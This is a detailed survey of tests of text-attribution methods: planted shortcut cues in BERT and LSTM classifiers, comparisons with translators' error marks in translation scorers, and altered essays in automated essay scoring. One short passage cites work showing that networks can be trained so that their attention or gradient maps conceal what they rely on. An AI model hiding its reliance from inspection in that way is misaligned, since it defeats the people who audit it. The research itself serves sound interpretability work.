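Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a full protocol for text. They copied random examples from an existing dataset, inserted cue words at random positions and set each label by the cue, whatever the text said. These examples made the dataset 20% larger. The cue words were new to the network's vocabulary, so no original text contradicted the rule. There were three kinds of rule:

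- **Single word:** one cue word means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Word in context:** the cue words determine the label only if a third special word also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both cue words appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-word rules imitate patterns that networks learn from real data. Sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews use ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself.

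Bastings and colleagues confirmed that the networks used the cue. On new texts that all contained a cue, BERT and an LSTM labelled more than 99.9% correctly on average. Networks trained only on the original data labelled 50% correctly, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

They then measured precision, the share of cue words among the top-ranked words, counting only the top word for a one-word cue and the top two for a two-word cue. A method that ranks one word of a two-word cue first and the other tenth therefore scores 0.5. The table averages precision over nine combinations of cue and dataset. The datasets were film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or acceptable. All the gradient methods in the table target the logit.

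| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient x input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vectors | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.85 |

### Small settings, large differences

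The first two rows use the same gradients. For BERT, using their length finds the cue almost every time, while using their mean misses it more than half the time. The best choice also depends on the network, since gradient x input works much better than the gradient's length for the LSTM but much worse for BERT. Only LIME exceeded 0.8 on both networks.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. That could explain why the gradient's length succeeded but not why gradient x input failed, scoring the same as integrated gradients with a zero baseline in all nine combinations. Both methods may have failed because BERT normalises each embedding before its first layer, which removes the effect of the embedding's length. Shrinking an embedding towards zero then hardly changes BERT's score, and both methods measure only the effect of that shrinking.

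With the mask token as baseline, explaining BERT's probability instead of its logit also lowered the precision of integrated gradients from 0.65 to 0.46, even with 1,000 points on the path. LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.68 with 100 samples to 0.82 with 1,000, but barely improved with more.

How a gradient is reduced to one score per word can affect what a study concludes. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reported that gradient methods found a planted word in film-review sentences only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to averaging the gradient's components.

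The results also depend on the choice of cue. With the LSTM, gradient x input found a single-word cue every time in all three datasets, but on full film reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the cue needed a second word as context.

The gradient's length succeeds at locating the cue, but it is unsigned, so it cannot show which label the cue supports. Each precision figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little.

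### Cues that the network ignores

A method could pass these tests by highlighting anything unusual. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checked for this with photographs of cats and dogs. One training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had none. The watermark helped predict the animal only in the first set, and networks trained on that set used it. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

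Five attribution methods still highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained at least 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while the kind of training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

Words have no edges or brightness, so the result may not carry over to text. But a made-up word could stand out in a similar way, for example because its embedding has an unusual length. Bastings and colleagues use the network trained without the cue only to check accuracy. Computing attributions for that network too would show whether a method highlights the cue even when the cue has no effect.

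Developers can deliberately cause the opposite error by training a network so that its maps no longer reveal what it relies on. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) and *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) both demonstrate this.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a developer who inspects heat-maps for hidden faults does not know which words to look for, and the fault may involve words that nobody would notice.

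Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted a cue of this kind in 12,000 beer reviews. They first randomized the labels so that the original text could not predict them. Otherwise, a network might ignore the cue and use the text. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could achieve only by using the articles.

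The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, so a developer looking at a heat-map would have seen almost no sign of the cue. Results also varied between training runs. In another version of the data, where only the articles in the first half of each review were informative, one network gave those articles nearly all its attention, but the average over 11 runs was 15.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. Attention probably failed partly because the recurrent network mixes information between positions.

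Zhou and colleagues tested five gradient and perturbation methods on photographs of birds. The networks relied almost entirely on an altered area that covered 40% of the image on average, but the best method, SHAP, placed only 69% of its attribution there. The methods usually detected a watermark better than its absence, even though a network can use either. The problem is worse for text because a highlight cannot mark missing words, such as the phrase "in conclusion" when a scorer lowers the grade of essays that lack it.

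Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, separated known from unknown cues, again using images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its predictions of other classes to that class, and as normal if every cue switched less than 10%.

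They compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using an index on which 1 means identical. Four gradient methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for defective dog classifiers and between 0.73 and 0.81 for normal ones, which did not use the tag. The maps therefore highlighted the tag almost as strongly for normal classifiers as for defective ones. The gap was wider on the hand X-rays, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81 for defective networks and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. All the methods performed poorly on the blur.

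To simulate an unknown cue, researchers compared the maps of defective and normal networks on images without the cue, and concluded that the maps gave no clear warning. Their results are less decisive. For hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer who has only the defective network cannot make this comparison.

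Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating of a defective classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median was the same whether or not participants had been told about possible cues. The only median below 3 came from participants who knew about the cues and saw results from a method that tests for a named concept, such as the tag.

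*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Training texts may also help. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* proposes highlighting words in the training examples behind a prediction. If a classifier labels "yo! that's sick" as toxic, the method could highlight the exclamation mark in the training example "shut up!", making it easier to see that the classifier associates exclamation marks with toxicity. In a small user study, highlighted training examples revealed more such patterns than highlights or training examples alone.

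### Attributions when there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead gave networks a task without any cue. Each text was a random sequence of 20 tokens with a random label. One dataset contained only the words "table" and "the" and full stops, another only full stops and commas, and the third a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. BERT and ModernBERT, a newer network of the same type, performed at chance level.

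When there is no cue to find, the highest-ranked token should be equally likely to appear at any position and to be any of the available tokens. Kamp and colleagues measured departures from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of six attribution methods, they calculated the distance between training runs, the distance from an even distribution, and the distance from the other methods. The table shows the distance from an even distribution, averaged over the methods.

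| Tokens in the texts | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stop, comma | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT's attributions favoured certain positions more, and ModernBERT's favoured certain tokens more. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off between position bias and lexical bias. They tested only two networks, so the pattern could equally be a difference between BERT and ModernBERT rather than a general rule. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias, reaching 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal the bias.

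The networks may cause some of the bias. Even a network that has learned nothing useful may respond slightly more to the first token than to the others, and an attribution that reflects this would be faithful. But the methods gave different results for the same networks, so the networks cannot be the only cause.

A strong cue should also reduce bias. In a second experiment, the networks identified texts that describe causes and effects, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each such text joined three sentences with causal wording, and the dataset included all six orders, so without bias the word with the highest attribution should fall in each sentence position a third of the time. BERT's attributions only slightly favoured the last sentence.

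### Gendered words and fine-tuning

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words as cues instead of made-up ones. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The network has to identify which version it is given. In a harder dataset, only the words that refer to the sentence's subject change, so "Aunt" stays in all three versions.

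The rest of the sentence is the same, so it is not enough to determine the right answer. Wilming and colleagues therefore scored each attribution by the share of its total that falls on the gendered words. They trained different parts of BERT to see how that choice affects the score. The table shows the accuracy of each network on the easier dataset.

| Parts trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
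| Classifier only | 98.7% |
| Classifier and embeddings, embeddings from scratch | 99.8% |
| Classifier and embeddings, embeddings fine-tuned | 99.8% |
| Classifier, embeddings and attention layers | 99.7% |

The four trained versions of BERT are almost equally accurate, but their attributions differ. On the easier dataset, the attributions were best for the two versions in which the embeddings were trained but the attention layers were not. Fine-tuning the attention layers as well made the attributions worse. A small one-layer network trained only on these sentences had better attributions than any version of BERT with almost every method. Integrated gradients, LIME and a gradient-based variant of SHAP worked best on BERT, but none of them did as well as scoring each word by its correlation with the label, which doesn't use the network at all.

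Wilming and colleagues attribute much of the difference to gender stereotypes that BERT learned before fine-tuning. If they are right, a low score does not necessarily mean that the attribution method is faulty. The word "kitchen" may push a network's output towards "female" even when "he" outweighs it and the answer is correct. A faithful attribution would then highlight "kitchen" and lose points, because the benchmark measures whether highlights match the words that are informative in the data, which may differ from the words the network uses.

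### From one strong word to many weak ones

Most text scores don't depend on a single decisive word. An essay grade may depend on hundreds of words that each move it by a few hundredths of a point. Suppose an attribution method makes errors of up to 0.3 points per word. It will always find a planted word worth 3 points, but it can reverse the order of two words worth 0.2 and 0.1. Passing a planted-cue test is therefore weak evidence that the rest of a heat map is right. Failing is more informative, because a method that misses a decisive word is unlikely to correctly rank words with small effects in the same network.

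Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created more realistic conditions by inserting actors' names into film reviews so that one name went with positive reviews and another with negative ones. With names in only 0.3% of the training reviews, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 77% to 44% when a test review contained the misleading name. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when a name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time.

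Eshuijs and colleagues then checked how well attributions separated the planted names from random ones. LIME did better than integrated gradients, as it had for BERT in the earlier tests. Their own method, which multiplies attention weights by the label information at each position, did about as well as LIME or better, depending on the measure. It needs one forward pass, where LIME used 3,000. A single name could still override the rest of the review, so the experiment covers rarer cues but not scores that depend on many small contributions.

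With natural cues, a word can correlate with a label without affecting the network. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested suspected cues by having a language model rewrite texts to remove each cue while keeping the meaning, then measuring how the prediction changed. In a dataset of sentence pairs with many correlations of this kind, for example between "never" and contradiction, BERT relied on nine of ten suspected cues and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. For sentiment, none of the suspected cues had a confirmed effect. If the rewriting changes nothing else that affects the prediction, such edits could show which natural cues a network relies on, one cue at a time, and explanations could be checked against the results.

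A scorer may reward cues that have no location in the text, such as length or sentence structure. Word highlights may reveal these cues no better than image maps revealed a blurred background, and tests with planted words cannot show whether the highlights reveal them.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test their chosen method on a network with a known cue before using it on the real network. For an essay scorer, a realistic test would plant several weak cues, each worth perhaps a tenth of a grade point, and compare the attributions with the known effects in size, sign and rank.

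## Comparison with human error marks, and how readers use highlights

Planted cues are artificial, and most of them are enough to determine a label on their own. Machine translation offers a more natural test, in which errors of varying severity lower a numerical score. A translation scorer predicts a quality rating, often between 0 and 100, from a source sentence and its machine translation. Translators already mark or correct the wrong words for developers and editors. If the scorer gives a low rating because of those words, an attribution of the rating should highlight them.

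Finding mistranslated words is harder than finding clues to sentiment in a film review, where "superb" is informative by itself. A mistranslated word may look normal until someone compares it with the source.

### Attributions of a sentence rating

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2021), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, ran this test on a scorer built from XLM-R, a multilingual network similar to BERT. The scorer reads the source sentence and its translation together and computes the rating from the classification marker's vector. It was trained only on human ratings of whole sentences. For the word labels, professional translators corrected the translations, and any word they changed counted as an error.

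The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To calculate it for one sentence, each wrong word is paired with each correct word, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the wrong word has the higher attribution. For example, if a translation has two wrong words with attributions of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct words with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the wrong word ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random attributions score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

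The table gives the average AUC for translations into English that people had rated below 70.

| Source of the word values | Romanian | Estonian | Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Attention, averaged over heads | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Random, as published | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Translation system's own word probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Network trained on word labels | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

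In Romanian, the word with the highest integrated gradient was wrong in 84% of sentences, although only 35% of all words were wrong. The scorer's ratings also correlated best with human ratings in Romanian, at 0.84 compared with 0.66 in the other two languages. This fits the idea that a better scorer relies more on real errors, but three languages are too few to establish it.

The row for random attributions is probably mislabelled. About 36% of the words in the Estonian sentences are wrong, so a random ranking should put a wrong word first in about 36% of the sentences, but the published figure is 65%. The row may belong to LIME, which Fomicheva and colleagues discuss with these results but do not list. On a larger set of sentences, random attributions had an AUC of 0.50 in all three languages, and LIME had 0.51 to 0.55.

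All the methods except LIME attributed the rating to the vectors in a hidden layer rather than to the input embeddings. Fomicheva and colleagues argue that attributions to an input embedding can hardly reveal a translation error, because the embedding holds no context. That reason is incomplete, because a gradient at the embeddings passes through every layer and so also depends on the source sentence. A more likely difficulty is that a mistranslation is a mismatch between two words, and a method that gives each word one number has to split the attribution for the mismatch between them. By the later layers, the network may have stored the mismatch at the position of the wrong word. In one Estonian example, the mistranslated name "Pilate" and the original name "Pille" both got high values.

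Layers 9 to 11 of the 12-layer network gave the best results. But an attribution to a vector in layer 10, like an attention weight, applies to a position rather than a word, so it does not predict the effect of deleting the word.

Another result suggests that rare words may explain the match instead. When the scorer predicted low quality, the words with the highest attributions in the later layers were mostly rare in the translation system's training data. Translation systems often get rare words wrong, so a scorer that penalised them would produce highlights that matched the error marks better than chance, even if it never compared the translation with the source.

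### The Eval4NLP shared task

Corrections are also an imperfect record of errors. One machine translation read "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The translator moved the date to the front and wrote "the retreating Austrians". The software that compares the two versions cannot represent a change of word order, so it labelled every word as an error.

Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021), in *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, therefore collected labels designed for explanations. Three or four annotators rated each translation and highlighted the words that justified their rating. In the example, most of them highlighted only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". For Romanian, annotators highlighted 13% of the translated words, whereas 22% of the words in the same data had been labelled as errors based on corrections. Cohen's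 kappa between annotators ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Six teams submitted a rating and a list of word values for each translation. The table gives the AUC on the translated words for some of the systems and for the organisers' LIME baseline.

| System | Source of the word values | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
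|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Attention trained on synthetic error labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel | Attention × vector length | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gringham | Words without a close match in the source | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| HeyTUDa | Combined gradient methods | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Baseline | LIME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The organisers concluded that error detection can be treated as explaining a rating. The results support this as a way to find errors, but the winning system, NICT-Kyoto, shows that word values can match human error marks while revealing little about the rating. On German–Chinese, its word values had an AUC of 0.85, while its ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with human ones. Another team's ratings had a correlation of 0.50, but its word values had an AUC of only 0.63. NICT-Kyoto had trained its attention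 to find errors by comparing machine translations with human ones, so the attention could find errors even when the rating was poor.

If a translation leaves out a word, annotators can mark the untranslated word in the source but nothing in the translation. Also, every marked word counts against the translation, so the test cannot show whether a method confuses words that raise the rating with words that lower it. This favors attention weights, which have no sign and so cannot distinguish the two.

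### Choosing attention heads by their match

IST-Unbabel was the best team that used no word labels for training. In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) searched the attention heads of a version of XLM-R with 24 layers of 16 heads. They computed the AUC of each of the 384 heads on Romanian validation sentences with word labels. Most heads were close to chance, and some were below it. The best head, in layer 18, reached 0.79, while the average of all heads in that layer reached 0.74.

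They then compared several attribution methods on the same scorer and the same validation sentences.

| Method | AUC on translated words |
|---|---|
| Attention × length of the value vector | 0.81 |
| Attention | 0.79 |
| Gradient × output of the attention step | 0.76 |
| Gradient × hidden vector | 0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 |
| Leave-one-out with mask tokens | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.59 |

The attention figure here is for the head that best matched the error marks out of several hundred, so attention's apparent lead may partly reflect that selection. Leave-one-out involved no such selection. It ranks near the bottom, although by definition it gives the exact effect of masking a single word.

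The team's final system, which combined selected heads from several networks, had an AUC of 0.88 on new Romanian sentences with new annotations, so the head's success is not an accident of the validation data. Some heads evidently attend to translation errors, but it is still unclear whether the rating depends on them. Suppose one head attends perfectly to errors but later layers ignore its output, while another attends to rare words and determines the rating. Someone selecting heads by error marks would pick the first head and present it as the explanation. A direct test would be to disable the chosen head and check whether bad translations get higher ratings.

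*Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that the best attention head of a translation system predicted quality much better than an average over heads. It also noted that identifying that head requires human ratings, so the method is not fully unsupervised.

In *COMETKIWI*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) made the explanation depend on the rating by multiplying attention by the length of the rating's gradient with respect to the value vectors. If the rating does not respond to a head's values, that gradient is zero and the head's weights drop out of the explanation. This makes the method more defensible, but it hardly changed agreement with the human error marks, which they measured by averaging AUC with two similar measures. With one of their networks, replacing vector lengths with gradient lengths raised the result from 0.562 to 0.563 on translations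 with corrections and from 0.510 to 0.524 on translations with expert error marks. Combining the five heads that best matched the labels raised these to 0.588 and 0.563, so most of the improvement came from further use of the labels.

They also tried ranking the heads without word labels. The scorer learns a coefficient for each head while learning to predict ratings, so a large coefficient indicates a head that contributes to the rating. Using the coefficients improved the match slightly on translations with corrections but not on those with expert marks. The coefficients are arguably a better guide to faithfulness than the match, because they come from the scorer's own task.

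### COMET and UniTE

The scorers described so far use only the source and the translation. Developers also use scorers that compare the translation with a human reference. Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) studied two of these, COMET and UniTE, in *The Inside Story*, using news texts and talks in which experts had marked errors under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. Both scorers are built on XLM-R. COMET encodes the source, translation and reference separately, then combines the three sentence vectors, whereas UniTE encodes all three texts together, so its attention can link a translated word to the matching word in the reference.

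The table gives the average AUC for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, with both the source and the reference available.

| Method | UniTE | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × length of the gradient | 0.693 | 0.669 |
| Attention | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Similarity to words in the source and reference | 0.646 | 0.669 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.606 | 0.582 |

For COMET, similarity to the reference alone scored 0.679, slightly better than any method in the table. Rei and colleagues conclude that the best explanation depends on the architecture. COMET's two leading methods, similarity and attention × gradient, differ little on this measure, and attention × gradient was ahead for English–German. The gap is wider on a second measure, the share of the marked words that a method ranks at the top, with 0.352 for similarity and 0.295 for attention × gradient.

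For each translated word, the similarity method finds the closest embedding in the reference. It uses neither COMET's rating nor the layers that compute it, so replacing those layers with random numbers would not change the highlights. The method's success therefore shows where COMET's encoder stores useful information, but doesn't explain how COMET arrives at a rating.

### When the highlights miss an error

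A mismatch between highlights and error marks is as ambiguous as a match. Rei and colleagues took correct Chinese–English translations and used software to add serious errors: invented content, negations, wrong names and wrong numbers. Invented content was the easiest error to detect from either scorer's highlights. COMET's highlights often missed the small, local errors, which were easier to detect from UniTE's. Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET, which encodes each sentence separately, may give similar vectors to different numbers, and they cite earlier work that found the same weakness by other means.

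If they are right, the highlights were faithful and the scorer failed to detect the errors. But the highlights alone could not have established this, because a poor attribution method applied to a good scorer would miss the same errors. The altered translations can show which one failed. If changing "15" to "50" barely lowers the rating, COMET has failed to detect the error. If the rating falls sharply but the number isn't highlighted, the attribution method has failed.

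Agreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the scorer works. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumorn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a German translation that uses the wrong verb and gets a score of 0.8. Any translator would explain the score by pointing to the verb, but if the scorer counted letters, the faithful explanation would be word length.

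Error marks are stronger evidence when the scorer must have used the errors. In one experiment, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped random words in half of a set of human translations and trained a network to recognise the damaged sentences. The network reached an F1 score of 0.97, which would be hard without detecting the damage. Attributions to the damaged words rose in the later layers, as they should have. This experiment is close to a planted-cue test, and its result supports the attribution method for obvious errors.

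For ordinary ratings, a match with human error marks shows that an explanation is plausible. It also makes the explanation somewhat more likely to be faithful if separate evidence shows that the scorer responds to the marked errors, and if nobody used the marks to choose the method, layer or heads. The studies above rarely meet the second condition. Even Fomicheva and colleagues chose the layer by its results on a development set. Basu and Chakraborty's near-zero correlations between human highlights and win rates, mentioned earlier, are another reason for caution.

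### Systems that mark errors directly

Since 2021, translation researchers have largely stopped extracting error marks from sentence ratings. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the modern approaches as prompting large language models and training on human error marks. Its example of a trained system is XCOMET, which learns to predict a rating for the sentence and an error label for each token.

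Juraska, Domhan and colleagues at Google (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, instead trained a language model, GemSpanEval, to write out each wrong passage in a translation with its severity and category. It also writes the surrounding words, so that software can tell which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong. It was competitive with XCOMET at finding errors. A different network, MetricX-25, produces the rating, so GemSpanEval's marks can all be correct without explaining MetricX-25's score.

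Evaluations in 2026 also compare predicted error marks with human ones. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) counts the overlapping characters and gives half credit when the severity is wrong. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) matches errors marked by language models to those marked by people, and separately tests whether the models can identify the better of two translations.

Researchers still use signals from inside a network, but these now tend to come from the translation system rather than the scorer. Sarti and colleagues tested ten such signals in 12 translation directions. How evenly the translation system spread its attention was nearly useless for finding errors. The best signal was how much a word's probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network. It performed about as well as XCOMET's yes-or-no labels, but clearly worse than XCOMET's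 probabilities.

Those yes-or-no decisions miss many of the words that translators change. In one English–Italian test, 51 to 60% of the words XCOMET marked were words a translator had changed, but it marked only 26 to 32% of all the changed words. An editor who reads only the marked passages would miss most of the changed words.

Part of the disagreement arises because people differ in what they mark as errors. When six professionals corrected the same translations, one person's changes predicted another's with an average F1 score of 0.41. XCOMET's probabilities, with the best possible threshold, reached 0.37. With only one set of corrections, the differences between the leading methods were often within the margin of error, so a ranking could depend on which translator supplied the labels. The same problem affects the older attribution studies that used a single correction of each sentence.

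### What readers see in a highlight

Even a faithful highlight can mislead if people misread the colours. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers 150 short review sentences with words shaded in red and asked how important one word had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so any pattern in the answers that the shade didn't explain came from the readers or the display.

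The shade had by far the largest effect, but it was not the only one:

- **Word length:** ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length:** the same shade seemed less important in a longer sentence.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their shade justified.
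- **Other shades:** readers judged a word partly by its rank among the colours in the sentence.
- **Practice:** ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

The effect of sentiment is the most troubling for anyone looking for faults in a scorer. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they saw no reason why a full stop would matter. If a scorer did grade by punctuation, such readers would discount a heat-map that faithfully showed this.

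Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real integrated gradients in place of random values. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The other effects were less consistent, and sentiment was statistically significant only in the first. In the third study, they also showed the values as bars of equal width beside the words, which removed the effect of word length but not most of the others. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors removed the effect of practice but made word length distort the ratings in a new way.

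In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment, with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia, and found that a word's neighbours also affect how important it seems. With random shades, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, because people read the two as a unit. A strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, neighbours also changed the ratings, but in a different pattern, and within phrases the effect came from the word on the right. The experiment therefore supports general caution about colouring the words of a phrase separately, but it provides no simple rule for correcting the colours.

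These studies asked people only to read the highlights, and crowd workers may read them differently from the teachers or developers who use a scorer every day.

### Highlights in professional work

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether error highlights help professional translators correct machine translations. In the main stage, 24 translators edited Italian or Dutch translations of the same English social media posts and medical abstracts. Each worked with one of four displays: no highlights, XCOMET's highlights, highlights based on the translation system's uncertainty, or highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The last kind is about the best that an automatic method could achieve.

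No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Differences between translators mattered more, and editing times were longer when a larger share of the text was highlighted. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than in a later stage without them, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. The effects of marks based on human corrections differed only modestly from those of automatic marks.

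Only three translators per language used each display, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The later stage also used different texts and came after more practice. The highlights marked suspected errors, which help an editor more directly than an explanation of a rating does. If marks based on other professionals' corrections help so little, more accurate attributions alone are unlikely to save editors much time.

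## Studies of essay and classroom scorers

A student who gets a low grade from an automated scorer will want to know which parts of the essay caused it. The translation studies checked highlights against human annotations of the text, but this is hard to do for educational scorers because their datasets usually contain only overall ratings. Researchers have instead judged the highlights by eye, or altered the text and rerun the scorer.

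### Gradients in an early essay scorer

Alikaniotis, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2016), in *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent scorer on nearly 13,000 school essays released for a 2012 competition. They trained its word embeddings partly to predict essay scores. This moved misspellings such as "labtop" away from the correct spelling, because misspellings are more common in weak essays.

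To find good and bad words, they set the network's target to the highest possible score and calculated how much training would then change each word's embedding. They repeated this with the lowest possible score and subtracted the second result from the first. A word counts as good if its embedding would need little change to reach the top score and a large change to reach the bottom one.

Some of the highlights looked sensible. They marked correctly placed punctuation as good and the error in "Being patience" as bad. But they also marked "satisfied" as bad in "which leaves the reader satisfied", and Alikaniotis and colleagues call this a mistake.

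However, the formula cannot separate good words from bad ones within an essay. The network's loss is the squared difference between its score *ŷ* and the supposed correct score. By the chain rule, the value of a word with embedding *x* is

2(*y*ₘₐₓ + *y*ₘᵢₙ − 2*ŷ*) × ‖∂*ŷ*/∂*x*‖

The part in brackets is the same for every word in the essay, and the gradient norm is never negative, so every word gets the same sign. That sign depends only on whether the essay scored above or below the middle of the scale. The table shows two invented words, using a score scale from 0 to 10. Negative values mean "good".

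| Gradient norm of the word | Essay scored 7 | Essay scored 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 2 |

The method is only a gradient norm with one sign for the whole essay. The word with the larger gradient norm therefore looks like the best word in the stronger essay and the worst word in the weaker one. Any mixture of red and green within one essay can come only from rescaling the colours.

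### Integrated gradients and altered essays

Two later studies applied integrated gradients, which does give each word its own sign, to essays from the same competition. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020) examined SkipFlow, a recurrent network designed to capture an essay's coherence, and MANN, which compares each new essay with stored examples of every grade. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) added a scorer built on BERT.

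One prompt asked students whether libraries should remove offensive books and films. These words typically received the most positive and most negative attributions:

| Scorer | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| SkipFlow | "of", "offensive", "movies", "censorship" | "the", "I", "to", "in" |
| MANN | "to", "of", "are", comma | "I", "shelf", "by", "shelves" |
| BERT | full stop, "the", "to", "and" | "I", separator, "said", "a" |

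Words about the topic received much attribution only in SkipFlow, where text after the first 30% of an essay received almost none. BERT's attributions fell mostly on the special markers at the start and end of the text. This may reflect the method more than the scorer, because integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also did poorly at finding planted words in BERT.

The experiments with altered essays are stronger evidence because they measure the scorers' responses directly. The table shows the average change in score that Singla and colleagues report. The deletion figures come from a story-writing prompt and cover essays whose scores fell.

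| Change to the essay | SkipFlow | MANN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Replace the top and bottom 10% of words with similar ones | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3% |
| Delete the 20% of words with the lowest attributions | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Delete the 80% of words with the lowest attributions | 30% | 15% | 22% |

Shuffling raised the score about as often as it lowered it. Two experts in language testing judged a sample of the altered essays and agreed that shuffled essays and those with deleted words deserved lower scores. Singla and colleagues conclude that the scorers treat an essay as a bag of words, in which order and context hardly matter. This conclusion fits MANN and BERT better than SkipFlow, whose scores changed several times as much after shuffling.

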